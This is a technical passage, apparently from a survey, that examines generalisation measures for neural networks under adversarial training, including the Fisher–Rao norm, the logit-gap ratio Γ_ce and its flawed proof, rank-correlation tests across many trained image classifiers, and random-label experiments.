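Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes the Fisher–Rao norm without changing any predicted class. The c^l rule does not hold for networks with biases, so Liang and colleagues set the biases to zero, which they found made little difference to accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The rule also does not hold with batch normalisation, which cancels any rescaling of the weights before it. We can still compute l times the root mean square of q for such a network, but the result is no longer the Fisher–Rao norm as Liang and colleagues define it.

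### Width and the clean gap

In the worked example at initialisation, the product of three Frobenius norms grew about 250-fold from the narrowest network to the widest. The Fisher–Rao norm should hardly change, because He initialisation keeps the outputs at about the same size at every width. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) reached the same conclusion for wide networks with random weights, using a different argument. The squared norm is θᵀIθ, where I is the Fisher information matrix. They show that the average eigenvalue of I shrinks in proportion to 1/h, where h is the width, while the sum of the squared weights grows in proportion to h, so the two effects roughly cancel.

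Liang and colleagues found something similar after normal training. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, without data augmentation or explicit regularisation. As the hidden layers got wider, the Fisher–Rao norm stayed about constant or fell. For networks with 200 to 1,000 units per layer, both the norm and the clean generalisation gap fell as width increased.

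The theory is much less complete for ReLU networks than for linear ones. For a deep linear network with one output, Liang and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most

r · √(d/n),

where r is the upper limit on the Fisher–Rao norm divided by l. Neither the width nor the depth appears separately, and √(d/n) is only about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. For ReLU networks, they describe a direct bound as challenging. Their result includes an additional error term, which measures how well networks with small spectral, group or path norms can approximate all the networks with a small Fisher–Rao norm. They do not show that this term is small.

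The Fisher–Rao norm also did poorly in a larger experiment on normally trained networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying seven settings, including width, depth and learning rate. The rank correlation between the norm and the clean generalisation gap was 0.078, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. If there are no ties, this means that the norm ranks about 54% of pairs of networks correctly.

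This result may slightly understate how well the norm works. Jiang and colleagues trained every network until its cross-entropy loss reached the same threshold. The loss on an image equals q plus the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so fixing the average loss probably leaves less variation in the norm. Even so, a measure that works only when the training losses differ would not be much use for comparing networks that fit their data equally well.

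### The largest logit gap

Yin and Ruan replace q with a simpler quantity, the largest gap between the logit of the true class and any other logit:

g = max over k ≠ y of |f_k − f_y|.

Since q is a weighted average of the differences f_k − f_y, its absolute value can't exceed g. Yin and Ruan then average g separately over the clean training images that the network classifies correctly, which gives G_C, and over those it misclassifies, which gives G_M. The logit-gap ratio is

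Γ_ce = (G_C − G_M) / G_M = G_C/G_M − 1.

A value of 0 means the two groups have the same average gap, and a value of 1 means the average gap is twice as large for correctly classified images. The next table shows an example with four invented images and three classes, A, B and C.

| Image | True class | Logits for A, B, C | Prediction | g | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5, 2, 1 | A | 4 | −0.21 |
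| 2 | B | 1, 2, 0 | B | 2 | −0.42 |
| 3 | C | 2, 1, 1 | A | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | A | 3, 4, 0 | B | 3 | 0.68 |

For image 1, the true logit is 5, and the other two are 3 and 4 below it, so g = 4. The average gap is G_C = (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for the correctly classified images and G_M = (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for the misclassified ones. Therefore Γ_ce = (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.

The largest gap, g, differs from the margin, which compares the true class with its closest rival. For a correctly classified image, g is the distance from the true class's logit to the lowest logit. In image 4, the logit for B is only 1 above that of the true class, but g is 3 because the logit for C is so low. With ten classes, an image can be very close to a decision boundary and still have a large g, as long as one class has a very low logit.

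The example also shows how far Γ_ce departs from the Fisher–Rao norm. The root mean square of q is 0.51, while the average gap is 2.5. The average absolute value of q is 0.32 for the correctly classified images and 0.63 for the misclassified ones, the reverse of their order by gap, so the same ratio computed from q would be −0.50 instead of 0.50.

This happens because a confident correct prediction contributes almost nothing to the Fisher–Rao norm. With two classes and the correct logit ahead by 5, g is 5 but q is only about −0.03. As a network becomes more confident on images it already classifies correctly, G_C and Γ_ce rise while the norm usually falls. Yin and Ruan's finding that Γ_ce rises with width is therefore consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that the Fisher–Rao norm stays constant or falls.

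Computing Γ_ce takes a single pass through the training images and needs no gradients or access to the weights. Another advantage is that Γ_ce, unlike the Fisher–Rao norm, stays the same if we multiply all the logits by a constant.

The main practical weakness of Γ_ce is its denominator, G_M, which is an average over misclassified clean training images. Γ_ce is therefore undefined for a network that classifies every clean training image correctly, such as the adversarially trained VGG-19 of Xiao and colleagues. Yin and Ruan's WRN-34-10, trained with PGD at λ = 1, reached 99.90% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so G_M would be an average over about 50 of the 50,000 images, some of which could be mislabelled. Anyone who reports Γ_ce should also report the number of misclassified images.

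### Sensitivity to width and λ

Yin and Ruan tested how Γ_ce responds to width and λ in networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images. They plotted the misclassified gap G_M against the correct gap G_C at various epochs and fitted a straight line for each setting, whose slope gives the rate at which G_M grows with G_C.

The slope fell from 0.73 to 0.55 as the width increased from 50 to 5,000 hidden units. It rose from 0.5 to 0.8 as λ increased from 0 to 1. If the lines pass through the origin, the slope equals G_M/G_C, so Γ_ce = 1/slope − 1.

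| Setting | Slope | Implied Γ_ce |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hidden units | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 hidden units | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Making the network wider therefore raises Γ_ce, and increasing λ, which weights adversarial training more heavily, lowers it. A wide network trained with a large λ could have the same Γ_ce as a narrow one trained with a small λ, so Γ_ce alone isn't enough to tell which setting has changed.

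The conversion from slope to Γ_ce is valid only if the lines pass through the origin. If the line were G_M = 1 + 0.55 · G_C, for example, Γ_ce would be 0.33 when G_C is 5 and 0.67 when it is 20, so Γ_ce would change during training even though the slope did not. The slopes are good evidence that width and λ affect the relationship between the two gaps, but the implied values of Γ_ce are approximate.

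The response to λ may arise because a larger λ makes the network less confident, as a larger attack radius did for Wen and colleagues. This would probably reduce the largest gaps most, and those tend to belong to correctly classified images. Width could have the opposite effect, because a wider network can more strongly separate the images it fits. Yin and Ruan did not test either explanation.

### A correlation that changes sign

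Yin and Ruan then compared Γ_ce with the clean-risk difference, the extra clean test loss that comes with adversarial training. They varied λ from 0.1 to 1.0 and the width from 50 to 5,000 units. Networks with a larger Γ_ce tended to have a larger clean-risk difference after 10 epochs, but the correlation was negative after 1,000 epochs.

They found the same change of sign in a broader test of three combinations of architecture and dataset, using 4,000 training images from MNIST and 10,000 from CIFAR-10. They describe the relationships as rough or general and give no correlation coefficients, so we cannot tell how often Γ_ce would rank two networks correctly.

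We can therefore use Γ_ce as a predictor only if we know which stage of training the network has reached. Yin and Ruan report the direction of the correlation at 10 and 1,000 epochs but not the epoch at which it changes. They trained their larger CIFAR-10 networks for 110 epochs, which is between the two. For a network trained for a typical length of time, we would not know whether a high Γ_ce is a good or bad sign.

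The correlation could also come entirely from λ and width. Jiang and colleagues warn that when an experiment varies only one or two settings, a setting may change both the measure and the outcome even if the measure itself has no effect. Judging by the fitted slopes, a larger λ seems to lower Γ_ce after 1,000 epochs, and it probably also raises the clean test loss. Those two effects would be enough to produce a negative correlation, and Γ_ce would then provide no information beyond λ, which the person training the network already knows.

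The positive correlation after 10 epochs is harder to explain. Either Γ_ce or the clean test loss must respond differently to λ early in training, but the fitted slopes don't show which, because each line combines many epochs. The normally trained network can't be the reason when only λ varies, because all the adversarially trained networks of a given width and training length are compared with the same one, and subtracting its loss doesn't change their order. Subtracting the loss can change the order when width varies, since each width has its own normally trained network.

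A better test would fix λ and the width and vary something else, such as the weight decay or the batch size. If Γ_ce still ranked the networks by clean test loss, it would be measuring something that λ and the width do not already determine. Nobody appears to have run such a test yet, or to have published a replication or criticism of the Γ_ce results since 2024.

None of these experiments concerns the robust generalisation gap. Γ_ce uses the logits on clean training images, and Yin and Ruan compared it only with a difference in clean test loss. The attack affects Γ_ce only through the weights that adversarial training produces. The robust gap and the clean-risk difference can rank networks in opposite orders, as they did for networks A, B and C, so even a perfect correlation with one would not be evidence of a correlation with the other. We could compute a similar ratio from the logits on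 attacked images, but it would be a new measure that needs its own tests against the robust gap.

### What the theorem implies

Yin and Ruan also present a theorem that relates Γ_ce to the Rademacher complexity of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the network classifies N_C of the n training images correctly and misclassifies N_M, and that there are K classes. Up to approximation, the theorem places the complexity between

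A − G_M · (Γ_ce · N_C/n + 1) · √N_C / n

and

A + G_M · (Γ_ce · N_C/n + 1) · √N_M / n,

where A = (√N_C + √N_M) · ln K / n.

A larger Γ_ce raises the upper bound and lowers the lower bound if everything else stays the same. For example, a network might misclassify 400 of 4,000 images in ten classes, with an average gap of 5 on those 400.

| Γ_ce | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.063 | 0.082 |
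| 1.0 | −0.096 | 0.094 |

Doubling Γ_ce widens the range at both ends, so the theorem does not imply that the complexity rises or falls. The lower bound is negative in both rows, which makes it uninformative because Rademacher complexity is never negative. With these numbers of correct and misclassified images, the lower bound is positive only when the average gap over all the images is below about 3.1, and the average gap in the example is 7.25 or 9.5.

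Yin and Ruan nevertheless use the theorem to explain the change of sign. When Γ_ce rises, the upper bound moves √(N_M/N_C) times as far as the lower bound. Early in training, when most images are misclassified, the upper bound moves further, which they associate with a positive correlation. Later, when most images are classified correctly, the lower bound falls faster, which they associate with a negative correlation. But the complexity can stay the same or rise while its lower bound falls. The explanation also works only if most training images are still misclassified after 10 epochs, which seems unlikely on MNIST.

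Another gap between the theorem and the experiments is that Rademacher complexity concerns the difference between training loss and test loss, whereas the clean-risk difference compares the test losses of two networks. Yin and Ruan infer a connection between Γ_ce and the clean-risk difference from the fact that width and λ affect both, but the theorem does not establish one.

Γ_ce is not really needed in the theorem either. The product G_M · (Γ_ce · N_C/n + 1) is the average gap over all the training images, written in terms of the two groups. We can check this with the four-image example, where the product equals 2 · (0.5 · 0.5 + 1) = 2.5. If we write G for this average, the bounds become A − G · √N_C/n and A + G · √N_M/n.

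### Problems in the proof

The proof has several errors, including one in the step from the Fisher–Rao norm to the logit gap. The norm divided by l is the root mean square of q, but Yin and Ruan replace it with the average absolute value of q, which is usually smaller. They then conclude that the norm divided by l is at most the average gap G.

This can be false. Suppose the network classifies ten images into two classes, getting nine right with a gap of 0.1 and one wrong with a gap of 10. The average gap is 1.09, but the root mean square of q is about 3.16. Using the root mean square gap instead of the average would repair this step, but Γ_ce would then no longer follow from the formula.

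Yin and Ruan next treat the average gap G as a limit on the gap for every image, but an average does not limit individual values. Among 4,000 images with an average gap of 5, one could have a gap of 20,000 if the others had a gap of 0. The limit on the Fisher–Rao norm does not rule this out, because confident correct predictions add almost nothing to the norm, however large their gaps are.

The random signs cause another problem. To get an upper bound, the proof replaces each loss with a larger number, which is ln K + G for a misclassified image. This raises the signed total when the loss has a positive sign but lowers it when the sign is negative, so the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. For example, replacing a loss of 1 with 3 changes −1 to −3.

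Once every image in a group has the same number in place of its loss, the signed total is that number times the sum of the signs. The expected sum of random signs is zero, but Yin and Ruan take the absolute value of this expectation to be about √N for a group of N images, which is roughly the expected absolute value of the sum. With two signs, for example, the possible sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which have an average of 0 and an average absolute value of 1. If the proof used zero, all the terms in the bounds would be zero.

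The division into correct and misclassified images is also a problem because it comes from one trained network, whereas Rademacher complexity takes the maximum over every network in the class. Another network with the same Fisher–Rao limit may misclassify different images, so N_C and N_M are not fixed for the class.

We can derive a valid bound from the Fisher–Rao limit, but it is much weaker than the theorem's. The loss on each image is q plus the entropy of the predictions, and the entropy is at most ln K. If the root mean square of q is at most G, the root mean square loss is at most ln K + G, and so is the Rademacher complexity. For ten classes and G = 7.25, this bound is about 9.6, while the theorem's is 0.082.

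This limit alone cannot give a much smaller bound. A sufficiently flexible network could have large losses on the images with positive signs and almost none on the rest, which would give a complexity of about 0.7 · G, or 5.1. Neither value shrinks as the number of training images grows. A proof would need more information about which functions the network can represent to obtain the missing factor of 1/√n, as Liang and colleagues did for deep linear networks.

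## Testing a measure by rank correlation over many trained models

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared 17 measures, including the norm products, with the robust generalisation gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether networks with higher values of a measure also had larger gaps. Within a single architecture, the Frobenius product and the path norm each ranked about two thirds of pairs of networks correctly. The experiment is much less informative about width and the trade-off factor, because neither varied by itself. Γ_ce was not among the 17 measures, and Yin and Ruan did not compare it with the gap either.

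### The 1,344 networks

The networks differ in eight training choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet18, WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 |
| Training method | normal, PGD adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1 or 10 |
| Optimiser | SGD, or SGD with AWP |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Data augmentation | no or yes |
| Extra training images | no or yes |
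| Early stopping | no or yes |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. A full grid would contain 1,536 networks. Normal training involves no attack, so the number of attack steps doesn't apply to it. This leaves 1,344 networks, 192 of them normally trained.

Kim and colleagues measured the robust gap in accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at radius 8/255. The gaps ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. They did not run AutoAttack on every network because it would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. On 30 publicly available models, the gaps under PGD and AutoAttack had an almost linear relationship, with two exceptions, so the choice of attack is unlikely to have changed the rankings much.

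### Counting pairs of networks

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ, compares every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

τ is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of pairs in the same order.

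Every pair of networks counts equally in the coefficient, whether the two differ in one training choice or in all of them. This can be misleading, as an invented example with two architectures and three levels of weight decay shows.

| Architecture | Weight decay | Measure | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | heavy | 50 | 30 |
| Small | medium | 60 | 40 |
| Small | light | 70 | 50 |
| Large | heavy | 150 | 10 |
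| Large | medium | 160 | 20 |
| Large | light | 170 | 28 |

Within each architecture, all three pairs agree, so τ is 1. In all nine pairs that mix the architectures, the large network has the higher measure but the smaller gap. Over all six networks, τ is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when we combine the groups.

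There are two ways to average τ over smaller groups. Jiang and colleagues introduced ψ. To compute it, we vary one choice while keeping all the others the same, compute τ in each resulting group and take the average. In the example, comparing the small and large networks gives a τ of −1 at every level of weight decay, so ψ for architecture is −1. Kim and colleagues introduced π, for which we hold one choice fixed within each group and let all the others vary. In the example, π for architecture is the average of τ within the small networks and τ within the large ones, which is 1.

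Both values are correct, because the measure predicts the effect of weight decay perfectly and the effect of architecture exactly backwards. Someone tuning a network they have already chosen would want a high π for architecture, while someone choosing between architectures would want a high ψ.

Kim and colleagues argue that ψ may not work well in the presence of Simpson's paradox, but π seems more vulnerable to it. Each τ inside ψ compares networks that differ in only one choice, whereas π for architecture fixes the architecture and still pools networks that differ in up to seven other choices. Jiang and colleagues describe a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. In their experiments it would have an overall τ of 0.362, but its ψ averaged over their seven choices would be only 0.11. Computing π with the batch size fixed would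 not reveal that the measure tracks only depth, because depth would still vary.

Their other objection to ψ is that it averages over groups with very different results. The standard deviations they report are large, but this is partly a result of arithmetic. The number of attack steps has only two options, so each group has two networks and its τ can only be 1 or −1. If the average is 0.62, as it is for the Frobenius product, the standard deviation must be about √(1 − 0.62²) ≈ 0.78. They report 0.79, and the rounding of the average explains the small difference. The standard deviations of π are usually smaller, partly because π averages a few values of τ, each computed from hundreds of networks.

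Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, judge a measure by its worst result rather than its average. They compared 24 measures over thousands of networks, using generalisation gaps on clean data. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap for at least one change of settings. The effects of changing width and depth were hard to predict reliably with any of the measures.

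### The norm results

Kim and colleagues folded batch normalisation into the preceding layer before computing the norms, but did not divide the norm products by a margin. To get the path norm, they squared every weight, fed in an image of all ones and added up the outputs. This works because the squared weights are never negative, so every path contributes. In the earlier two-input example, the hidden units would be 9 and 41, and the output would be 4 · 9 + 1 · 41 = 77, the same as the sum over paths.

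| Measure | All networks (τ) | Architecture fixed (π) | Only architecture varies (ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius product | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Spectral product | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| Distance from starting weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Parameter count | −0.03 | – | 0.05 |

The correlation for the Frobenius product doubles when the architecture is fixed. The logarithm of the product is roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and 140 to 200 for WRN-28-10, so every WRN-28-10 ranks above every ResNet18, however the networks were trained.

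Most of this difference comes from the number and size of the layers, because Kim and colleagues add up the logarithms of the layers' squared norms. Under He initialisation, a layer's squared Frobenius norm is about twice its number of output channels, so a layer with 160 channels adds about 5.8 and one with 640 adds about 7.2. Ten extra layers would add 60 or more before any training. Doubling the width would add 0.69 per layer, or about 19 over 28 layers.

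We can also estimate how well the Frobenius product ranks networks with different architectures. With 448 networks per architecture, about a third of all pairs have the same architecture. If τ is 0.37 for those pairs and 0.18 overall, it must be about 0.09 for the mixed pairs, so only about 54% of them agree. The same calculation for the path norm gives 0.35, so the path norm works about as well between architectures as within them. But mixed pairs usually differ in other choices too. When only the architecture changes, the path norm's average τ falls to 0.22.

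The result for a fixed architecture doesn't seem to depend on one influential choice. For the Frobenius product, ψ was between 0.35 and 0.62 for each of the seven choices other than architecture. These values are better evidence for the measure than the π of 0.37, because each comparison changes only one choice.

The spectral product did not have a strong correlation under any condition. This is a difficulty for the theory, because the bounds based on spectral norms have the weakest explicit dependence on width. However, the correlations are for the product alone, and the bounds also include a margin and other factors.

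### The role of training fit

The average cross-entropy on attacked training images was a much stronger predictor, with a τ of −0.78, meaning that networks with a lower training loss tended to have larger gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing this loss beyond a certain point may harm robust generalisation.

A simpler explanation is that the loss largely reflects how well the network fits its attacked training data, and the gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy. Suppose three networks have robust training accuracies of 60%, 80% and 100%, and all have a robust test accuracy of 50%. Their gaps are 10, 30 and 50 points, and ranking them by training loss would probably give exactly the reverse order of ranking them by gap, even though they do equally well on new images. Similarly, some of the real networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but none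 exceeded about 65% on the test set.

Networks that fail under attack strengthen the correlation further. The 192 normally trained networks should have very high attacked losses and almost no gap, like network N in the earlier example. Failed runs of adversarial training show the same pattern. In the results published with *MAIR*, the code library that accompanies the experiment, one WRN-34-10 has a best robust accuracy of 10.00%, no better than guessing. With the training method fixed, the average correlation for attacked cross-entropy weakened to −0.58.

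Choosing a network with a high attacked loss in order to get a small gap would be a mistake. The attacked loss had a correlation of −0.58 with robust test accuracy, so the networks with high losses and small gaps tended to be less robust on new images. The path norm had almost no correlation with robust test accuracy (0.02), although its correlation with the gap was 0.35.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training every network at the same training loss. This is harder with adversarial training, because TRADES and MART minimise different losses. Kim and colleagues instead grouped the trained networks by their cross-entropy under attack, in bins 0.1 wide, and computed τ within each bin.

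| Measure | All networks | Similar attacked loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Frobenius product | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Spectral product | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Parameter count | −0.03 | −0.23 |

The input-gradient norm is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the clean training images. Its correlation with the gap is negative, so networks with steeper losses tended to have smaller gaps. Part of this probably reflects training fit again, because the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes as a network becomes confident in the right answer. But the correlation is still −0.35 among networks with similar attacked losses. Clean cross-entropy had a correlation of only 0.03 in the same bins, so differences in clean fit do not explain the remaining correlation either.

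Wu and colleagues claim that wider networks have larger local Lipschitz constants. Even if they do, their robust gaps are not necessarily larger. An estimate of the local Lipschitz constant had a correlation of −0.23 with the robust gap and −0.40 with robust test accuracy. Networks with higher estimates therefore tended to be less robust on new images but to have smaller gaps, presumably because they were also less robust on the training images.

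Among networks with a similar attacked training loss, architectures with more parameters tended to have smaller robust gaps. This fits Rice and colleagues' finding that wider networks reach a lower robust test error, but with only three architectures we can't tell whether width or depth was responsible.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis on networks with an attacked cross-entropy of at most 1.5, which excludes the ones that fail under attack. The overall correlation for the path norm rose to 0.63 or 0.68 (they give both figures), while the Frobenius product stayed at 0.16. When only early stopping varied, the path norm's average correlation was 0.88. It therefore distinguishes an early checkpoint from a final one well, although the two usually also differ in fit.

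A linear formula that combined attacked cross-entropy with the path norm explained 87% of the variation in the gap among these networks. Replacing the path norm with the parameter count also gave 87%, so the path norm added little to what the training loss already explained. Using the input-gradient norm instead gave 91%.

### Weaker correlations on public models

RobustBench is a public collection of adversarially trained models from many research groups. Kim and colleagues computed the same measures for more than 100 of its models, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Attacked cross-entropy and the input-gradient norm still had consistent correlations with the robust gap on all three datasets, while the norm measures did worse.

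| Measure | CIFAR-10, all models | CIFAR-10, architecture fixed | CIFAR-100, all models | CIFAR-100, architecture fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Frobenius product | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Fixing the architecture helps again, most clearly for the path norm on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-10, the standard deviations across architectures (0.26 for the path norm and 0.40 for the Frobenius product) are larger than the average correlations. Kim and colleagues suggest that differences in activation functions and training data may affect the norms. If so, fixing the architecture is not enough to make a norm reliable for comparing models from different sources.

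### What the grid leaves out

Width never varies alone in this experiment. WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10 have the same widening factor but different depths, and ResNet18 differs from both in depth, channel counts and block design. With plain PGD training, the best robust test accuracy in the *MAIR* results was 52.73% for ResNet18, 56.00% for WRN-28-10 and 56.19% for WRN-34-10. The six extra layers in WRN-34-10 made little difference, so the gain from ResNet18 to WRN-28-10 may well come from width, but those two networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

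The trade-off factor hardly varies either. Changing from normal training to PGD adversarial training moves λ from 0 to 1, with no values in between. β is not among the eight choices. Kim and colleagues give no value for it in their training details, saying only that they followed common settings, and the instructions for *MAIR* do not give one either. If Kim and colleagues used the same β for every architecture, the wide networks may have been at a disadvantage, since Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger β.

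Jiang and colleagues varied width by itself, but they used normal training and measured clean gaps. Across widths, the average correlation with the gap was 0.178 for the path norm, −0.240 for the spectral bound and −0.171 for the parameter count. The negative value for the parameter count means that wider networks tended to have smaller clean gaps.

Even a close estimate of the true gap ranks the widths poorly, so these values are not as weak as they look. Jiang and colleagues tested this baseline by ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The ranking had a correlation of 0.714 over all the networks but only 0.360 across widths, because networks that differ only in width often have similar gaps. The path norm scored about half as high as this baseline. Kim and colleagues report no such baseline for robust gaps, which makes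 their ψ values harder to judge.

### Larger tests since 2023

No large test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare complexity measures with the robust generalisation gap while varying both width and β, though several come close in one respect.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varies the architecture but keeps β at 1, on the grounds that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage over ordinary adversarial training. It covers 40 pretrained architectures, six datasets and 1,440 training configurations. However, it uses "robust generalization" to mean performance under new kinds of perturbation, rather than the gap between performance on training and test data.

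*Concave Certificates* (2026) varies width separately from depth and input dimension in convolutional networks adversarially trained on MNIST. Over ten runs at each attack strength, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth. The gap was larger for small images than for large ones, the opposite of what Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett found for linear classifiers. The experiments vary the attack strength but not the trade-off factor, and robust gaps on MNIST are usually small anyway.

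*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers many architectures but correlates its scores with accuracy instead of the robust generalisation gap. The scores come from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the output on another. Scores from kernels computed on attacked images correlated more strongly with accuracy than those from kernels computed on clean images.

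The largest recent test, *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), did not include adversarial attacks. It evaluated more than 40 measures over 10,000 training configurations, using ordinary test images and images that were corrupted or came from a different source. Many norm and margin measures correlated negatively with the generalisation gap on both kinds of test data. On ordinary images, many of them still did comparatively well when only the weight decay varied, whereas most measures of every kind often failed when only the learning rate varied. A test in which networks differ mainly in weight decay would therefore make norms look better than they are.

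*Position* (2025) reports that many generalisation measures reverse their trends after small changes to training that leave the predictor essentially the same. These results concern clean gaps, but there is little reason to expect the measures to be more stable under adversarial training, where the gap is more sensitive to the training settings.

### A test that separates width from β

A fairly small grid could fill this gap. One option is to train 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with widening factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10, using TRADES with β set to 1, 3, 6, 12 and 18. Three levels of weight decay and three random seeds for each combination would give 4 · 5 · 3 · 3 = 180 networks, less than a seventh as many as Kim and colleagues trained. The factor λ would need a separate grid of networks trained with PGD adversarial training.

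The grid allows four comparisons.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What a high correlation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Width | β, weight decay, seed | The measure predicts the effect of width |
| β | Width, weight decay, seed | The measure predicts the effect of β |
| Width and β together | Weight decay, seed | The measure can weigh the two effects against each other |
| Weight decay and seed | Width, β | The measure adds something to knowing the width and β |

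The comparison with width and β fixed is the most demanding. A measure that only rises with width could do well in the first row but would be useless for ranking the nine networks that share a width and a β. Those nine networks form 36 pairs, so the 20 combinations of width and β provide 720 pairs. The random seeds show how much the gap varies by chance, and pairs whose gaps differ by less than this should get little weight.

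Training fit needs to be controlled separately. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) does this for clean gaps by fixing the dataset, architecture and training algorithm, and keeping only networks with a sufficiently small training loss. For robust gaps, a strict loss limit could exclude all the narrow networks, because they may never fit the attacked images well. It would be better to save checkpoints throughout training and compare the networks twice, once at the end and once at a cross-entropy, measured on attacked images, that even the narrowest network can reach.

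Each measure should also have to beat three simple alternatives (width, β and the attacked training loss) and a noisy version of the true gap. The same networks can be used to test predictions of the clean gap and robust test accuracy. Predicting the clean-risk difference would require another 36 networks, trained normally, one for each combination of width, weight decay and seed.

A measure could pass one part of this test and fail another. The Frobenius product, for example, normally grows with width. If robust gaps shrink with width at a fixed training loss, as the parameter-count result suggests they might, the product would rank the widths in the wrong order. It could still help compare values of β at a single width.

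## Further tests: random labels, curvature and effective dimension

A rank-correlation test can make a measure look better than it is if all the networks learned from correct labels. Including networks trained on random labels makes the test much harder. If we draw every training label at random from the ten classes, a network can fit the labels only by memorising them, and its expected accuracy on new images is 10%, whatever its architecture. A network that fits these labels almost perfectly therefore has a gap close to the maximum, so a sound measure must rate it as more complex than a network of the same architecture that generalises from true labels.

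### Adversarial training on random labels

Dong and colleagues ran this experiment in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, using WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. TRADES with β = 6 fitted the random labels on attacked images almost perfectly, but PGD adversarial training at λ = 1 did not converge, even with larger networks or different optimisers. PGD training converged at a radius of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

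TRADES fit random labels with the same architecture, so the network's capacity can't be the obstacle. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Training converged when they started with the clean loss and raised λ gradually from 0 to 1. Whether a network fits random labels therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on its size.

They also trained twelve networks with TRADES, half on true labels and half on random ones, using six combinations of regularisers. Each cell below gives robust training accuracy, robust test accuracy and the robust gap, in per cent.

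| Regularisers | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65 / 37.47 / 62.18 | 99.55 / 0.15 / 99.40 |
| Data augmentation | 97.03 / 45.37 / 51.66 | 86.10 / 0.24 / 85.86 |
| Weight decay | 99.53 / 38.94 / 60.59 | 99.53 / 0.23 / 99.30 |
| Dropout | 99.40 / 39.86 / 59.54 | 92.23 / 0.17 / 92.06 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28 / 49.16 / 48.12 | 69.62 / 0.24 / 69.38 |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20 / 41.64 / 57.56 | 81.57 / 0.19 / 81.38 |

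With random labels, robust test accuracy is far below 10% because the attack changes nearly all of the predictions that were correct by chance. The smallest gap with random labels, 69.38 points, is larger than the largest gap with true labels, 62.18. A measure that increased with the gap would therefore rank all six random-label networks above the six trained on true labels.

Dong and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the regularisers do not significantly affect the ability to memorise attacked images. Clean training accuracy on random labels stayed above 99% in every case, but augmentation with weight decay reduced robust training accuracy from 99.55% to 69.62%. Their broader point, that explicit regularisation can't fully explain robust generalisation, is sounder because the network without any regulariser still reached 37.47% robust test accuracy with true labels.

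### How four measures did

Dong and colleagues computed four measures for networks trained on true and random labels:

- the product of the layers' spectral norms, divided by a margin
- the sum of the layers' ℓ1 norms, divided by a margin
- the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input
- the flatness of the loss with respect to the weights, based on how much the attacked loss changes when the weights move in a random direction

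The first three measures failed because some networks trained on random labels had lower values than networks trained on true ones, despite having larger gaps. Dong and colleagues describe the flatness measure as more reliable. They plotted the results without giving values or rank correlations, so it is unclear how many of the 36 pairs that mix true and random labels each measure ranked incorrectly.

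The failure of the input curvature is perhaps not surprising, because the TRADES penalty flattens the output around each training image whether or not the label is right. A low curvature there may only mean that training succeeded. The choice of margin could also affect the two norm measures. Only two of the six random-label networks have at least 95% robust training accuracy, so for the other four the 5th-percentile margin on attacked images would be negative.

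The experiment refutes the claim that a lower value of any of these three measures guarantees a smaller robust gap. It does not refute the theoretical bounds, since a bound far above 100% holds for both kinds of network. The measures may still be useful among networks trained on true labels, where a practitioner would use them. The four measures tested did not include the Frobenius product, the path norm or Γ_ce, and the experiment did not vary the width or β.

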